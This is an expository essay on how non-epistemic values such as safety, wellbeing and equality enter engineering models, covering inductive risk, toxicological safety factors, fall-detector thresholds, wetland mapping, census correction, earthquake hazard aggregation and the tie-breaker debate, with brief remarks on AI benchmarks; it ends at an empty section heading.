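# Non-epistemic values in engineering models and in the evaluation of AI systems

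## What are non-epistemic values?

Non-epistemic values are the things people prize for reasons other than gaining knowledge, such as safety, wellbeing, equality, sustainability and profit. Philosophers of science contrast them with epistemic values, such as accuracy and predictive power, which people prize because they help us find out how the world is. The contrast matters because many scientists and engineers think that only epistemic values should guide technical work. On that view, an engineer who models a flood should try to represent it accurately, without letting anyone's hopes or fears about floods influence the model.

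Quality control in a factory shows why this is hard to live up to. An inspector cannot test every item in a batch, so she tests a sample and uses a statistical model to infer the state of the rest. The model's confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be before she passes the batch. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) compares two such decisions, one about a drug that may contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient and the other about a lot of machine-stamped belt buckles that may be defective. The arithmetic can be the same for both, but we would demand far more confidence about the drug because a mistake there could kill people. That difference comes from what people care about, not from the sample data.

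A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. People choose the tasks and decide how much a wrong answer lowers the score, although the resulting number looks impersonal. Someone may also have set the score at which a developer must restrict a system. We need a usable account of non-epistemic values before we can ask whether these choices depend on them.

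### McMullin's definition and two revisions

Much of the later debate starts from *Values in Science*, McMullin's 1982 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association (reprinted as McMullin, 2012). McMullin argued that scientists choose between theories by weighing the qualities a good theory ought to have, not by applying rules, and that competent people can weigh these qualities differently. His list includes predictive accuracy, internal coherence, consistency with other theories, the power to unify separate fields, and fertility, meaning a theory's capacity to yield new predictions and extensions. In his example, Einstein and Bohr disagreed about whether quantum theory was a good theory, not about its predictive accuracy, partly because Einstein gave more weight to coherence and simplicity.

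McMullin called these qualities epistemic because scientists presume that they promote "the truth-like character of science". He wrote that an epistemic value is one we have reason to believe will "help toward the attainment of such knowledge" if we pursue it. He grouped political, moral, social and religious values together as "non-epistemic".

The philosophers Sven Diekmann and Martin Peterson find an ambiguity in McMullin's account, which ties epistemic values to truth in one sentence and to knowledge in the next. Knowledge, as philosophers usually understand it, requires both a true belief and good grounds, or warrant, for holding it. An engineer may correctly believe that a small change to one parameter will cause a large change elsewhere in a complex system, but have no idea why, or whether it will always happen. Her belief is true but lacks the warrant needed for knowledge. The distinction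 affects whether simplicity is an epistemic value. Someone studying an economy could try to hold a million true and slightly different beliefs about as many mechanisms, but she might do better to drop most of them and gather solid grounds for a few hundred central ones. She would end up with fewer truths and more knowledge, so simplicity counts as epistemic if the goal is knowledge, but its status is doubtful if the goal is truth.

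This reading of McMullin is a little unfair. He wrote "such knowledge", referring to the previous sentence, where he explains that science is truth-like in being the most secure knowledge we have of the world. Diekmann and Peterson replace "such" with an ellipsis, which makes the two sentences look more independent than they are. McMullin also had more doubts about simplicity than they suggest, calling it a "more problematic" candidate than the rest of his list. But they are still right that anyone who defines epistemic values by a goal has to say what the goal is.

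Their first revision widens the definition. Inquirers want more than new knowledge. A Venn diagram, for example, adds no facts, but it helps people grasp the facts they have. Under the revised definition, a value is epistemic if we have reason to believe that pursuing it will help toward *epistemic goals*, and all other values are non-epistemic.

Diekmann and Peterson then reject this version themselves. Whether simplicity helps is an empirical matter that varies from case to case, since some things worth knowing are complicated. Simplicity would therefore be an epistemic value in one investigation and a non-epistemic value in another. McMullin accepted that consequence. He held that a value is non-epistemic "in the context in question" when nobody can make a sufficient case that imposing it will improve the fit between theory and world. Diekmann and Peterson object that values do not change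 kind in this way, even if scope matters more to a physicist than to a structural engineer. In their final definition, an epistemic value is one that, if people pursue it, will "in each and every case" help toward at least one epistemic goal of science or engineering. All other values are non-epistemic.

### Does any value help in every case?

This test is very demanding, and simplicity seems to fail it. Diekmann and Peterson gave up an earlier version of their definition because they thought simplicity sometimes produces no knowledge at all. Read strictly, their current definition puts simplicity in the same class as profit, although they also call simplicity a paradigm of an epistemic value.

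The philosopher of science John Norton gives a reason to expect such failures. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* he argues that simplicity has no evidential force of its own, and that when it guides scientists well, it is a proxy for background facts about their subject. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's because it traced the coordinated wobbles of the planets to one cause, the motion of the Earth from which astronomers watch them. Where a subject has no such common cause, preferring simple accounts will mislead people. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, goes further and doubts that any quality of a theory is a criterion of epistemic worth independently of context. On one common reading, a simple theory posits few kinds of entity. Longino finds that feminist scholars instead value theories that give different kinds of entity equal standing,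 and she asks why simplicity should be considered more "cognitive" than such equal standing.

Accuracy looks safer, and Longino notes that agreement with the data appears on both the traditional and the feminist lists, but accuracy on the data in hand does not help in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* uses curve fitting to show that accuracy and simplicity can conflict, because a more complex curve can pass closer to a set of noisy measurements. Past some point, however, the extra complexity only follows the noise, and the curve predicts new measurements worse than a simpler one would. Accuracy about new cases is a stronger candidate, but McMullin warned that enforcing even this demand mechanically could be disastrous for science, since nearly every young theory is wrong about some things and needs time to develop.

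Diekmann and Peterson could reply that their definition requires a value to benefit only one epistemic goal, "whatever those goals are". If accurate prediction is an epistemic goal, then pursuing accuracy serves it automatically. But simplicity also qualifies under this rule, because a simpler account is usually easier to understand, and the Venn diagram example made understanding a goal. The definition therefore excludes nearly everything or admits a great deal, depending on which goals count, and nobody has listed them. It would also seem to count honest reporting as an epistemic value, since honest reporting promotes knowledge much more reliably than simplicity does, yet McMullin set it aside as a moral value that communal inquiry needs.

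None of this turns safety or profit into an epistemic value. What fails is the attempt to sort qualities into two classes permanently, and there are less ambitious ways to keep the distinction:

- Daniel Steel, in *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* (2010), asks whether a value promotes the attainment of truths, and lets it do so either intrinsically or extrinsically.
- Heather Douglas, in *The Value of Cognitive Values* (2013), breaks up the traditional list. Some items are minimal criteria for a theory, some are pragmatic considerations, and some give genuine assurance that the evidence supports it.
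- Wendy Parker, in *The Epistemic Projection Approach to Values in Science* (2023), invites readers who doubt the distinction to substitute "social and ethical values" for "nonepistemic values" and read on.

For engineering, something close to McMullin's context-dependent view is enough. Whether a value is epistemic depends on why someone prizes a quality in the decision at hand. A designer who wants a simple model because a complicated one would fit noise has an epistemic reason, but if she wants it because it will run on a cheap chip, her reason is financial. Some cases are borderline, but when an engineer weighs a patient's safety against the price of a device, there is little doubt that both values are non-epistemic.

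### The value-free ideal and inductive risk

Hardly anyone thinks science could do without values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four stages at which they might enter: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and applying the result. Few people object when public need guides the choice of problem. The dispute is about gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. According to the value-free ideal, scientists should keep non-epistemic values out of these two stages as far as they can, while epistemic values are allowed. This is a claim about how scientists ought to reason, so evidence that many of them fall short does not refute it. The ideal is appealing because political and commercial interests can distort science. The Soviet state sentenced the biologist Nikolai Vavilov to death because his genetics clashed with official ideology, and he died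 in prison. In more ordinary cases, corporate sponsorship biases research toward the results the sponsor wants.

Even so, Elliott reports in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that most philosophers who work on the subject now think the ideal is untenable. One of the main reasons is the argument Rudner made with his examples of the drug and the belt buckles.

Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgment, a decision that depends on what they hold to be better or worse and not on the facts alone, when they accept a hypothesis. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. Whoever accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner set aside weaker arguments based on the value judgments people make when they decide to have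 a science at all or to study one problem rather than another. A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that those decisions come before the science starts, so Rudner looked for a value judgment within the scientific method.

Statistical tests make that decision explicit. If a chemical has no effect, a test at the 5 per cent significance level will still report one about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook passage saying that there was "nothing sacred" about the levels then in common use (5, 1 and 0.3 per cent). Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, describes the choice of level for a chemical that may cause cancer. A looser level produces more false positives, so people condemn harmless chemicals, while a stricter level produces more false negatives, so carcinogens stay in use. With a given test and amount of data, moving the level to reduce one kind of error increases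 the other.

Philosophers call this *inductive risk*: the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim, with the harm each error does. A little arithmetic shows how much the harms matter. Let *p* be the probability that a batch of the drug is safe, *A* the harm of passing an unsafe batch, and *B* the harm of scrapping a safe one. Passing the batch carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and scrapping it carries *p* × *B*. An inspector who wants to do the least expected harm should therefore pass the batch only if

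*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

If the two harms are equal, she can pass any batch that is more likely safe than not. If a poisonous batch is 99 times as bad as a wasted one, she can pass a batch only if *p*, the probability that it is safe, exceeds 0.99. The sample is evidence about *p*, but not about how bad a death is compared with a wasted batch.

Letting values influence how much evidence we demand does not justify wishful thinking. The amount of evidence we should demand before trusting a chemical depends partly on how bad it would be to trust it if it were dangerous, but how pleasant it would be if the chemical were harmless doesn't affect whether it is. Magnus, following Douglas, bases the argument on this difference and counts only the harms and benefits of *believing* a claim, given that it is true or given that it is false.

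Inductive risk also arises before the final decision to accept or reject a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Douglas's study of experiments on rats exposed to dioxin, in which experts often disagreed about whether a tissue sample was benign or cancerous. A pathologist who classes the doubtful samples as cancerous raises the tumour count before anyone chooses a significance level.

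The person who runs a test may not hold the values behind it, or even know of them. Magnus gives the example of a hospital technician who prepares blood results by the standard procedure. Other people decided how that procedure balances errors, perhaps long ago, and the technician may be unable to say what the balance is. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" from Per Wikman-Svahn for the way old values persist in a lasting practice, sometimes in circumstances where people would now choose differently. In other cases nobody weighed the errors, because an engineer on a deadline shipped whatever worked, but the software's users still face the risks.

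McMullin, among others, replied that theoretical scientists need not accept hypotheses in Rudner's sense, but he granted that the harms matter once people apply a theory in medicine or engineering.

### The parts of a model and of a benchmark

An engineering model is a simplified representation of a thing or process, together with its assumptions, built for a purpose. In Diekmann and Peterson's example, a model of the solar system represents the planets and their relations to one another, and many such models assume that planets are perfectly round. The purpose determines whether the model must output a number, a characteristic behaviour, or an evaluation such as "safe".

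The factory inspector's model has the same parts. It represents a batch as a collection of items, each good or bad, and rests on the assumption that she drew her sample at random. She uses it to decide whether to ship the batch, and without that purpose she would have no reason to set a confidence level. A wearable fall detector likewise needs thresholds because its purpose is to call for help when an elderly patient falls.

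Every model leaves something out, and its builders can't decide which omissions are tolerable without considering the model's purpose. A model that treats planets as perfect spheres is accurate enough to predict where Mars will appear tonight, but not to keep a satellite in a precise low orbit, because the Earth's bulge at the equator affects the orbit.

A benchmark consists of tasks, data, a metric and a ranking. The tasks are what the AI system has to do, such as answer medical questions or repair software. The data are the particular questions or files, usually with reference answers. The metric is the rule that turns the system's answers into a number. The ranking orders AI systems by that number, often after somebody has weighted and combined several results into one score.

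The designers of a benchmark for AI systems that will advise patients might collect a thousand multiple-choice questions from medical examinations and rank the systems by the share they answer correctly. They would be assuming that the answer key is right and that examination questions can stand in for the questions patients ask. The second assumption concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. They would also be giving every question one mark, so missing a heart attack would lower a system's score as much as confusing two mild rashes.

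## Where do values enter engineering models?

Values can affect any of the many choices an engineer makes in building a model. Diekmann and Peterson illustrate this with four cases, from toxicology, home care, landscape mapping and the US census. The value enters at a different point in each: the properties the model represents, its thresholds, its assumptions, or the choice between rival models. Work on earthquakes, wind power and energy planning adds several more such points. Whether engineers should let values affect these choices is a separate question.

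### Safety factors in a reference dose

Toxicologists who assess a chemical want to know how much of it people can safely take in every day. They can seldom test this on people, so they start with animals and look for the highest dose at which they observe no harm. They call it the no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL. They then divide it by a series of safety factors to get a *reference dose* for humans:

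reference dose = NOAEL / (animal factor × human factor × duration factor × database factor × modifying factor)

The animal factor allows for physiological differences between animals and humans, and the human factor for differences among people. Both are commonly 10. The duration factor, usually below 10, is larger than 1 when toxicologists have only short-term observations but people will take in the substance for years. The database factor, between 1 and 100, covers gaps in the data. The modifying factor, also usually below 10, covers anything unforeseen.

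Suppose that rats show no harm at 50 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 10 for differences between rats and humans, and by another 10 for variation among humans, gives 0.5 mg per kilogram. If the rat study was short, a very cautious toxicologist might divide by 10 again, which gives 0.05 mg. For someone who weighs 70 kg, that one decision lowers the daily limit from 35 mg to 3.5 mg, although the rat data are the same. With every factor at the top of its usual range, the divisor would approach a million.

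The reference dose errs on the low side on purpose, because toxicologists would rather restrict a harmless dose than allow a harmful one. Someone who only wanted to predict the dose that harms humans would use the best estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. She would consider the differences between rats and humans, but she wouldn't always divide the rat dose, because humans might be less sensitive than rats to some chemicals. Multiplying the factors adds further caution, because it allows for the possibility that humans are more sensitive than rats, that a particular person is more sensitive than most humans, and that the harm takes years to appear, all at once.

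Diekmann and Peterson use the case to show that safety determines which properties a model represents. Safety also affects the size of each factor, where facts and values are harder to separate. A factor of 10 for human variation reflects both an estimate of how much people differ and a decision about how many of the most sensitive people to protect, and nobody can tell from the number how much each contributed. The formula also has no term for what people lose when they give up a useful substance. The omission hardly matters for a food dye but could matter a lot for a disinfectant that keeps drinking water clean.

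### When should a fall alarm sound?

Diekmann and Peterson take their fall detector example from KSERA, a research project on home care for elderly people. The patient wears the device, which registers a fall as a sequence of four phases: weightlessness while the patient and the detector drop together, impact, inactivity while the patient lies still, and a change in orientation from upright to lying. If the detector records all four in this order, it alerts a healthcare provider.

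The engineer has to decide how hard the impact must be, and how long the patient must lie still, for an event to count as a fall. A patient who drops onto a sofa for a nap may produce a mild version of all four phases, while one who slides slowly down a wall may hardly produce the first two. No setting will separate every fall from every nap, so the engineer has to choose which mistakes to tolerate.

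The drug inspector's rule carries over to the alarm. Let *p* be the probability, given the sensor readings, that the patient has fallen, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed fall, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F* and staying silent one of *p* × *M*, so the alarm should sound when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

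If a missed fall is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a 1/5, or 20 per cent, chance of a fall. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of a fall should therefore set off the alarm if the ratio is 19, but not if it is 4. We could not determine which ratio is right by using better sensors.

Even if engineers don't know *p*, they can compare settings by their results. Suppose that over a year a sensitive setting would catch every fall and raise 40 false alarms, while a stricter one would miss one fall and raise 10 false alarms. The sensitive setting catches one more fall but raises 30 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed fall is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

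Even an engineer who cares only about safety has a reason not to choose a very sensitive setting. Diekmann and Peterson point out that a detector that keeps going off irritates the patient, who may stop wearing it. False alarms can therefore lead to missed falls. Suppose each false alarm carries a 1 per cent chance that the patient stops wearing the detector, and that an abandoned detector leads, on average, to one missed fall. Then *F* is at least 1 per cent of *M*, and the threshold cannot drop below about 1 per cent, however bad a missed fall is.

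The formula also does not specify whose losses to count. A false alarm annoys the patient and sends the provider on an unnecessary visit, whereas a missed fall hurts mainly the patient. A provider that considered only its own budget would choose a higher threshold than most patients would. Developers face a similar trade-off when they decide which test results should lead them to restrict an AI system.

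### Wetlands that look like errors

Planners and engineers model landscapes with geographic information systems, which store terrain as a grid of cells, each with a whole-number height and a label as land or water. Nearly all of these systems assume that streams are fractal, meaning that a small part of the network looks like the whole, and that a single cell lower than its neighbours is noise. The first assumption lets a modeller draw a realistic network from few data points. The second is usually correct, because rounding heights to whole numbers creates false pits and surveyors sometimes happen to measure the bottom of a small hollow.

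But some low cells are wetlands. Jenkins and McCauley, from whom Diekmann and Peterson take the case, point out that wetlands do not follow the fractal pattern and that many are smaller than a single cell. The models therefore misrepresent or omit them. A planner who trusts the map may overlook places that absorb floods, refill groundwater and shelter unusual plants and animals.

A modeller deciding whether to fill in isolated low cells on a map has to weigh two kinds of error: erasing a real wetland and drawing one that isn't there. Diekmann and Peterson describe this as a conflict between sustainability and the epistemic values of accuracy and predictive power, but that can't be quite right, since a map that omits a real wetland is inaccurate too. Suppose a map has 1,000 such cells, of which 950 are measurement errors and 50 are wetlands. Filling them all in gets 50 cells wrong, and keeping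 them all gets 950 wrong. Filling them in therefore produces fewer errors, but keeping them is better if losing a wetland is more than 19 times as bad as drawing one that isn't there.

The arithmetic is the same as for the fall detector, with a 5 per cent chance that a given low cell is a wetland. The assumption acts as a threshold, but a modeller can adopt it without stating how bad each of the two errors would be. A modeller could also pay someone to inspect the doubtful cells, which is better than guessing.

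Programmers wanted clean stream networks, and other people then used the software for landscape management, where wetlands matter. Jenkins and McCauley's title refers to "unintended consequences", which could arise without anyone thinking that wetlands were worthless. The case shows how an assumption can affect values that nobody considered. Strictly speaking, sustainability did not influence these models.

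### Two ways to correct a census

The US government counts the population every ten years and uses the result to allocate seats in Congress and federal funds. Census takers miss members of ethnic minorities more often than they miss other people. Statisticians can try to correct for this, but they have to choose a model. Before the 1990 census, the Census Bureau proposed one that it said would improve the data overall. Independent statisticians proposed alternatives designed to reduce the undercount at the regional level.

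The difference matters because seats and funds depend on each region's share of the population. If two regions have a million inhabitants each, and the census misses 1 per cent of the people in one and 5 per cent in the other, the counts are 990,000 and 950,000. The region with the larger undercount then receives about 49 per cent of any fund that the government divides between them by population, and loses roughly $1 million of every $100 million. Scaling up both counts by the same proportion would correct the national total but leave the unfair division unchanged.

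A few years before the census, officials decided against the independent statisticians' model. According to the statistician Stephen Fienberg, their motives were political and economic and had nothing to do with the quality of the statistics. He argues that equality was a reason to use the model. Diekmann and Peterson ask the reader to suppose that his account of the motives is correct, and do not check it.

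That makes the census the weakest of their four cases. If Fienberg is right, officials rejected a good model for political reasons, which is what defenders of the value-free ideal worry about. Statisticians also came to widely accept the independent models eventually, so accuracy and equality may have favoured the same choice. Still, the example of the two regions does not depend on anyone's motives. A correction can work well for the national total but poorly for regional shares, and a statistician deciding which to prioritise needs to know what the count is for.

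### Combining models of earthquakes

Earthquake engineers often keep several models, because records of past earthquakes usually cover only a few centuries and fully testing a hazard model would take thousands of years of data. *Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering* (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023) describes how analysts combine rival models to estimate *seismic hazard*, the probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given intensity within a given period. A common standard is a 10 per cent probability in 50 years, which corresponds to shaking that occurs about once in 475 years.

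Analysts first select the published models that could apply to the site. A panel of experts then evaluates the models and gives each a weight. Finally, an integrator combines them in a *logic tree*, a diagram whose branches stand for alternative models and parameter values. This produces a family of estimates, from which someone must choose the figure the builders should use.

Suppose that five equally credible models put the yearly chance of destructive shaking at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 in 10,000. The median is 2 and the mean is 4. Engineers who design for the mean use a figure that none of the models produced, and Zanetti and colleagues note that perhaps no single expert would endorse it. A decision-maker might reasonably ignore the extreme model for a storage building in a quiet region, where a collapse would kill nobody, but might use the highest estimate for a power plant. Practical considerations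 also affect the choice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose means for its reactor safety criteria because they are easier to compute than percentiles and fit more easily into a cost–benefit analysis. Averaging all the experts' estimates also protects decision-makers from criticism if the forecast fails.

Values thus also enter at aggregation, in addition to the four points Diekmann and Peterson identify. Zanetti and colleagues think non-epistemic values justify the aggregation, while epistemic values such as fit with historical data justify the selection and evaluation of models, even if prestige or personal ties sometimes interfere.

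Their own account of the Fukushima disaster suggests that this division is too neat. The plant's risk analysts considered no earthquake larger than one of magnitude 7.8 in 1938, and concluded that a tsunami could reach at most 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high. Analysts for the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, had included an earthquake from the year 869, with an estimated magnitude of 8.3, and had allowed for a tsunami of 13.6 metres. The 2011 tsunami did not disable that plant.

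Deciding whether to include an earthquake from 869 is part of selecting evidence. The earthquake's magnitude is uncertain, and how much uncertainty an analyst should tolerate depends partly on what will happen if she wrongly leaves it out. This is Rudner's argument, applied to a phase that Zanetti and colleagues consider epistemic. Aggregation, however, may have an epistemic justification. Zanetti and colleagues mention a reviewer's suggestion that Condorcet's jury theorem could support it. According to this theorem, the majority of a group of independent judges, each more often right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them.

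### Where the system ends and what to improve

Sterrett argues in *The morals of model-making* that interests and values come up while the engineer is at work, as well as before and after modelling. The paper considers the alternative view that values enter only when a client decides what she wants and, later, what to do with the result, while building the model is a purely technical task.

One of her examples is a screen that keeps debris out of the emergency pumps in a nuclear power plant. In certain accidents, operators seal the reactor building, and these pumps recirculate the water that has collected at the bottom. An engineer would naturally model the screen's hole size, strength and resistance to corrosion and earthquakes. But a clogged screen lowers the pressure at the pump's inlet and can ruin the pump, and nobody can clean the screen during an accident.

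Unusual events at working plants showed that fibres and sludge could block the flow. Cleaning cloths, flecks of paint and loose insulation from elsewhere in the building can end up on the screen. Its performance therefore depends on how strictly managers enforce cleanliness rules throughout the life of the plant. Sterrett concludes that engineers must account for such social arrangements when they model a machine.

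Much of the work of finding what blocks a pump is factual, since cloths clog screens whatever anyone values. But an engineer can't trace every possible cause, and how far she should look depends on how bad a blockage would be. A garden pond pump warrants less effort than one whose blockage would do serious harm. Drawing the boundary of a system therefore resembles choosing which properties to represent, except that the candidates include the habits of cleaners and managers.

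In another of Sterrett's examples, engineers changed what they were trying to improve. They used to judge a wind turbine by what share of the wind energy passing through its rotor it turned into electricity. The theoretical maximum is just under 60 per cent, and large horizontal-axis turbines already come fairly close to it. But these turbines have to stand far apart because each one disturbs the air behind it.

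The engineer John Dabiri asked what share of the wind energy entering a whole wind farm becomes electricity. The answer depends partly on the turbines' spacing and direction of rotation, which do not appear in a model of a single turbine. Fish in a school benefit from each other's wakes, and Dabiri's group tried the same idea with 6 and later 18 small vertical-axis turbines, placed close together and turning in opposite directions. Each of these is less efficient on its own than the best horizontal-axis turbine, but Sterrett thinks the pilot studies support the possibility that a farm of them might get more electricity from the same land.

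The earlier engineers had calculated correctly, but they had optimised the single turbine, while people who want wind power care about the whole farm's output and its effects on the surroundings. Sterrett thinks concern about the harm large turbines do to wildlife and neighbours probably helped prompt the new question. That is a guess, and a wish for more electricity per hectare would explain it equally well. Her argument about timing is stronger, because if engineers can find a better target while modelling, the original specification cannot contain every value that shapes the result.

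### Design and energy models

Engineers also build models to create things that do not exist yet. *Values in engineering models* (Zwart, Jacobs and van de Poel, 2013) addresses the social ramifications of this kind of modelling. A laboratory version of a water-treatment plant is also a model, and 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes a project on the risks of scaling one up to a full-size plant. Researchers who do this have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and their decision affects the other people who will live with the plant.

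*Models in Engineering Design as Decision-Making Aids* (Eckert and Hillerbrand, 2022) describes a more everyday example. A manufacturer gave a group of master's students its computer models of several kayaks. The students turned them into an adjustable model, from which the company could 3D-print a boat to suit a particular person's body and experience. Kayakers want different balances between manoeuvrability and stability, so the best shape depends on who will paddle. The students left their model to later developers, whose needs were not yet clear. When models are passed on in this way, a choice made for one purpose can remain in a model used for another, as it did with the wetlands.

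Energy modellers face this problem on a much larger scale, because governments use their work to plan decades ahead. For *What do energy modellers know?*, Silvast, Laes and colleagues interviewed 40 modellers in British universities, 28 of them doctoral students. Nearly all had a background in engineering or physics and most came from a few institutions, so their views may not be typical.

Many of the modellers cared more about whether a model was useful to policymakers than about its accuracy. One, who modelled buildings and had sat on policy panels, was content with a model that gave a wrong answer but pointed a decision-maker in the right direction: "It has failed as a physics tool but succeeded as a decision-making tool." This is sensible up to a point, since no model of a building will predict everything its occupants do. But if the method is weak, the modeller needs some other reason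 to think the direction is right, and she could easily mistake the policy she already favours for the right one. Silvast and colleagues also found that modellers often relied on common sense about what policymakers need, without knowing much about how governments make decisions.

Even the choice of software can involve values. Some doctoral students used whatever their supervisors passed on or their colleagues could help them with. Others weighed proprietary programs, which are easier to use, against open-source ones, which crash more often but let other researchers inspect and adapt them. Silvast and colleagues connect open-source models with trust and a more egalitarian science.

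Values can also enter when modellers report their results. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a policy that offsets investment risk leads to 20 to 50 per cent more onshore wind power in the model. Concluding that governments should adopt the policy also requires judging that the extra wind power is worth its cost, which running the model cannot establish.

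Modellers also decide which results to show readers. A model with ten uncertain inputs, each of which can be low, central or high, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of inputs, and only one uses the central value for every input. When a study presents this one as its main projection, readers learn very little about the other 59,048. Elder and colleagues report that most studies that explore uncertainty vary only the input data, not the model's structure.

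Energy models can affect where money goes. Modelled plans have often given a large role to hydrogen, biofuels and carbon capture, although the models only partly represent public acceptance and limits on land. Earlier projections treated solar panels and batteries as marginal, but both are now central to energy planning. Elder and colleagues object to the authority that people gave to the projections, and do not blame modellers for failing to foresee this change.

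### What could users see?

If a toxicologist prints the NOAEL and every safety factor next to the reference dose, a reader who wants less caution can undo part of the division, which isn't possible with the final figure alone. The chemical in the example above got 0.05 mg because its data were short-term, but a better-studied, more toxic chemical with a NOAEL of 5 mg and a divisor of 100 would get the same figure.

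The wearer of a fall detector notices the false alarms but cannot know what another setting would have done. If the manufacturer published the threshold as a probability, anyone could work out how bad a missed fall would have to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify it. A threshold of 10 per cent, for instance, makes sense only if a missed fall is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The manufacturer may never have considered that ratio, but patients and their families could still say whether they agreed with it.

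Geographic models gave users less evidence of the modeller's choices, because a wetland that the software has filled in looks like ordinary ground. In the census case, outside statisticians knew the rival models and could argue about them, though the motives for the decision remained a matter of interpretation. Earthquake analysts can show the whole family of estimates along with the figure they chose. Energy models can be opaque even to the people who run them, because some depend on data and assumptions that the modeller cannot obtain.

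One remedy is to document a model's assumptions with special care, as *Ethical issues in engineering models* (2011), written by an operations researcher, recommends. This would help most where the modeller knows she has made a choice. But Eckert and Hillerbrand observe that engineers rarely reflect on the nature of their models, and that often only the designers understand how a model relates to what it represents. A programmer could have perfectly documented the rule for filling in low cells and still not mentioned wetlands.

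## Should values shape engineering models?

A defender of the value-free ideal can accept that safety, wellbeing and equality influence engineering models, and reply that engineers ought to keep them out. Diekmann and Peterson therefore need an argument about how engineers should work, in addition to their examples of how engineers do work. They give one in four steps:

1. People develop models with one or more goals in mind, and they ought to.
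2. Sometimes one of these goals is non-epistemic, and it ought to be.
3. How accurately a model reflects a non-epistemic goal depends on the influence of non-epistemic values.
4. Therefore, non-epistemic values influence some models, and they ought to.

The first two steps are hard to deny. People build fall detectors to get help to patients, and it would be strange to tell them to want something else. Diekmann and Peterson also point out that their argument does not derive an "ought" from an "is", because its premises already contain an "ought". Any weak point in the argument is in step 3.

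They support step 3 by arguing that every model leaves out some aspects of what it represents. Engineers can therefore always build rival models for the same problem, and how well each one performs depends on what people find desirable given the goal. Engineers' choices about which properties to represent and which assumptions to make depend on this too.

This doesn't quite establish step 3. Parents buy a bath thermometer to avoid scalding a baby, which is a non-epistemic goal, but an engineer who cared only about measuring water temperature accurately would build them a good one. "Influence" is also ambiguous. Values may lead someone to commission a model, which defenders of the value-free ideal have always allowed. Values challenge the ideal only if they also give engineers reasons for the choices they make while building the model.

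Step 3 is better supported when pursuing the goal makes the model less accurate. An engineer who only wanted to classify events correctly would choose the stricter of the two fall detector settings compared earlier, because it makes 11 mistakes a year instead of 40. But if a missed fall is bad enough compared with a false alarm, patients are better off with the sensitive setting, and an engineer who ignores their wellbeing will choose the wrong setting for them. The conclusion is only about "some models", so one case like this is enough to support it.

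However, the conclusion is weaker than the claim Diekmann and Peterson set out to defend, that non-epistemic values are "as important as epistemic ones" when engineers look for the best model. The four steps don't compare the importance of different values, so someone could accept every step and still insist that safety should count only when accuracy doesn't settle which model is best.

### Tie-breakers or equals?

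Diekmann and Peterson find roughly a tie-breaker view in Daniel Steel's work. Engineers first compare models by how well they represent the world, and they may consider safety or fairness only where that comparison doesn't settle the matter. Steel and Whyte (2012), in *Environmental Justice, Values, and Scientific Expertise*, also reject the value-free ideal but restrict how values may interact with science. They would give epistemic values priority in any conflict, provided the research is feasible and ethical.

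The "tie-breaker" view is less restrictive than its name suggests, because evidence leaves a great deal open. Sensor data may show that a patient has a 10 per cent chance of having fallen, but they don't show whether that is enough to call for help. Steel can let engineers decide that on the basis of wellbeing, but he can't let them choose an epistemically worse model because it is better for patients.

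Elliott and McKaughan (2014), in *Nonepistemic Values and the Multiple Goals of Science*, argue that such a choice can be legitimate. They think we can judge scientific representations by how well they fit both the world and their users' needs, and that for practical purposes those needs sometimes override epistemic considerations.

One of their two case studies is a quick method of assessing toxic chemicals that California tested. It was slightly more likely than the standard method to declare harmless chemicals dangerous and dangerous ones harmless. But the standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while they waited for assessment. The other case concerns wetlands. Developers in the United States who destroy a wetland can compensate by paying to restore another, so regulators have to decide how much restoration makes up for the loss. They use rapid methods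 that score a few features, although ecologists could build far more detailed models.

Steel replies, in *Accepting an Epistemically Inferior Alternative* (2016), that neither case shows anyone accepting an epistemically inferior option. Elliott and McKaughan's reading assumes that waiting for a slow, reliable method is epistemically better than accepting a quick, less reliable result, and that a detailed model is epistemically better than a simple one. Both assumptions are doubtful. Suppose 100 chemicals need assessment and 20 are harmful. In one year, a standard method that is right 95 per cent of the time but handles only 10 chemicals will identify about 2 of the harmful ones. A quick method that is right 90 per cent of the time and handles all 100 will identify 18, though it will also wrongly flag 8 harmless ones. The quick method will produce 90 correct results and the standard method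 9 or 10, so someone who cared only about knowledge might well choose the quick one too. A simpler model also sometimes predicts better than a detailed one, as with the curves fitted to noisy measurements.

I think Steel's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, though it also makes his own position less demanding. If speed and simplicity count as epistemic advantages whenever they produce more knowledge, prioritizing epistemic values will seldom deprive users of what they need. The fall detector is a harder case for him because we may prefer the sensitive setting even though it makes more mistakes. He could answer that both settings use the same estimate of the chance that the patient has fallen, and that sounding an alarm is an action rather than a belief. Whether non-epistemic values may outrank accuracy in a model then depends on whether the alarm threshold is part of the model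 or part of how people use it.

### Could engineers leave the values to others?

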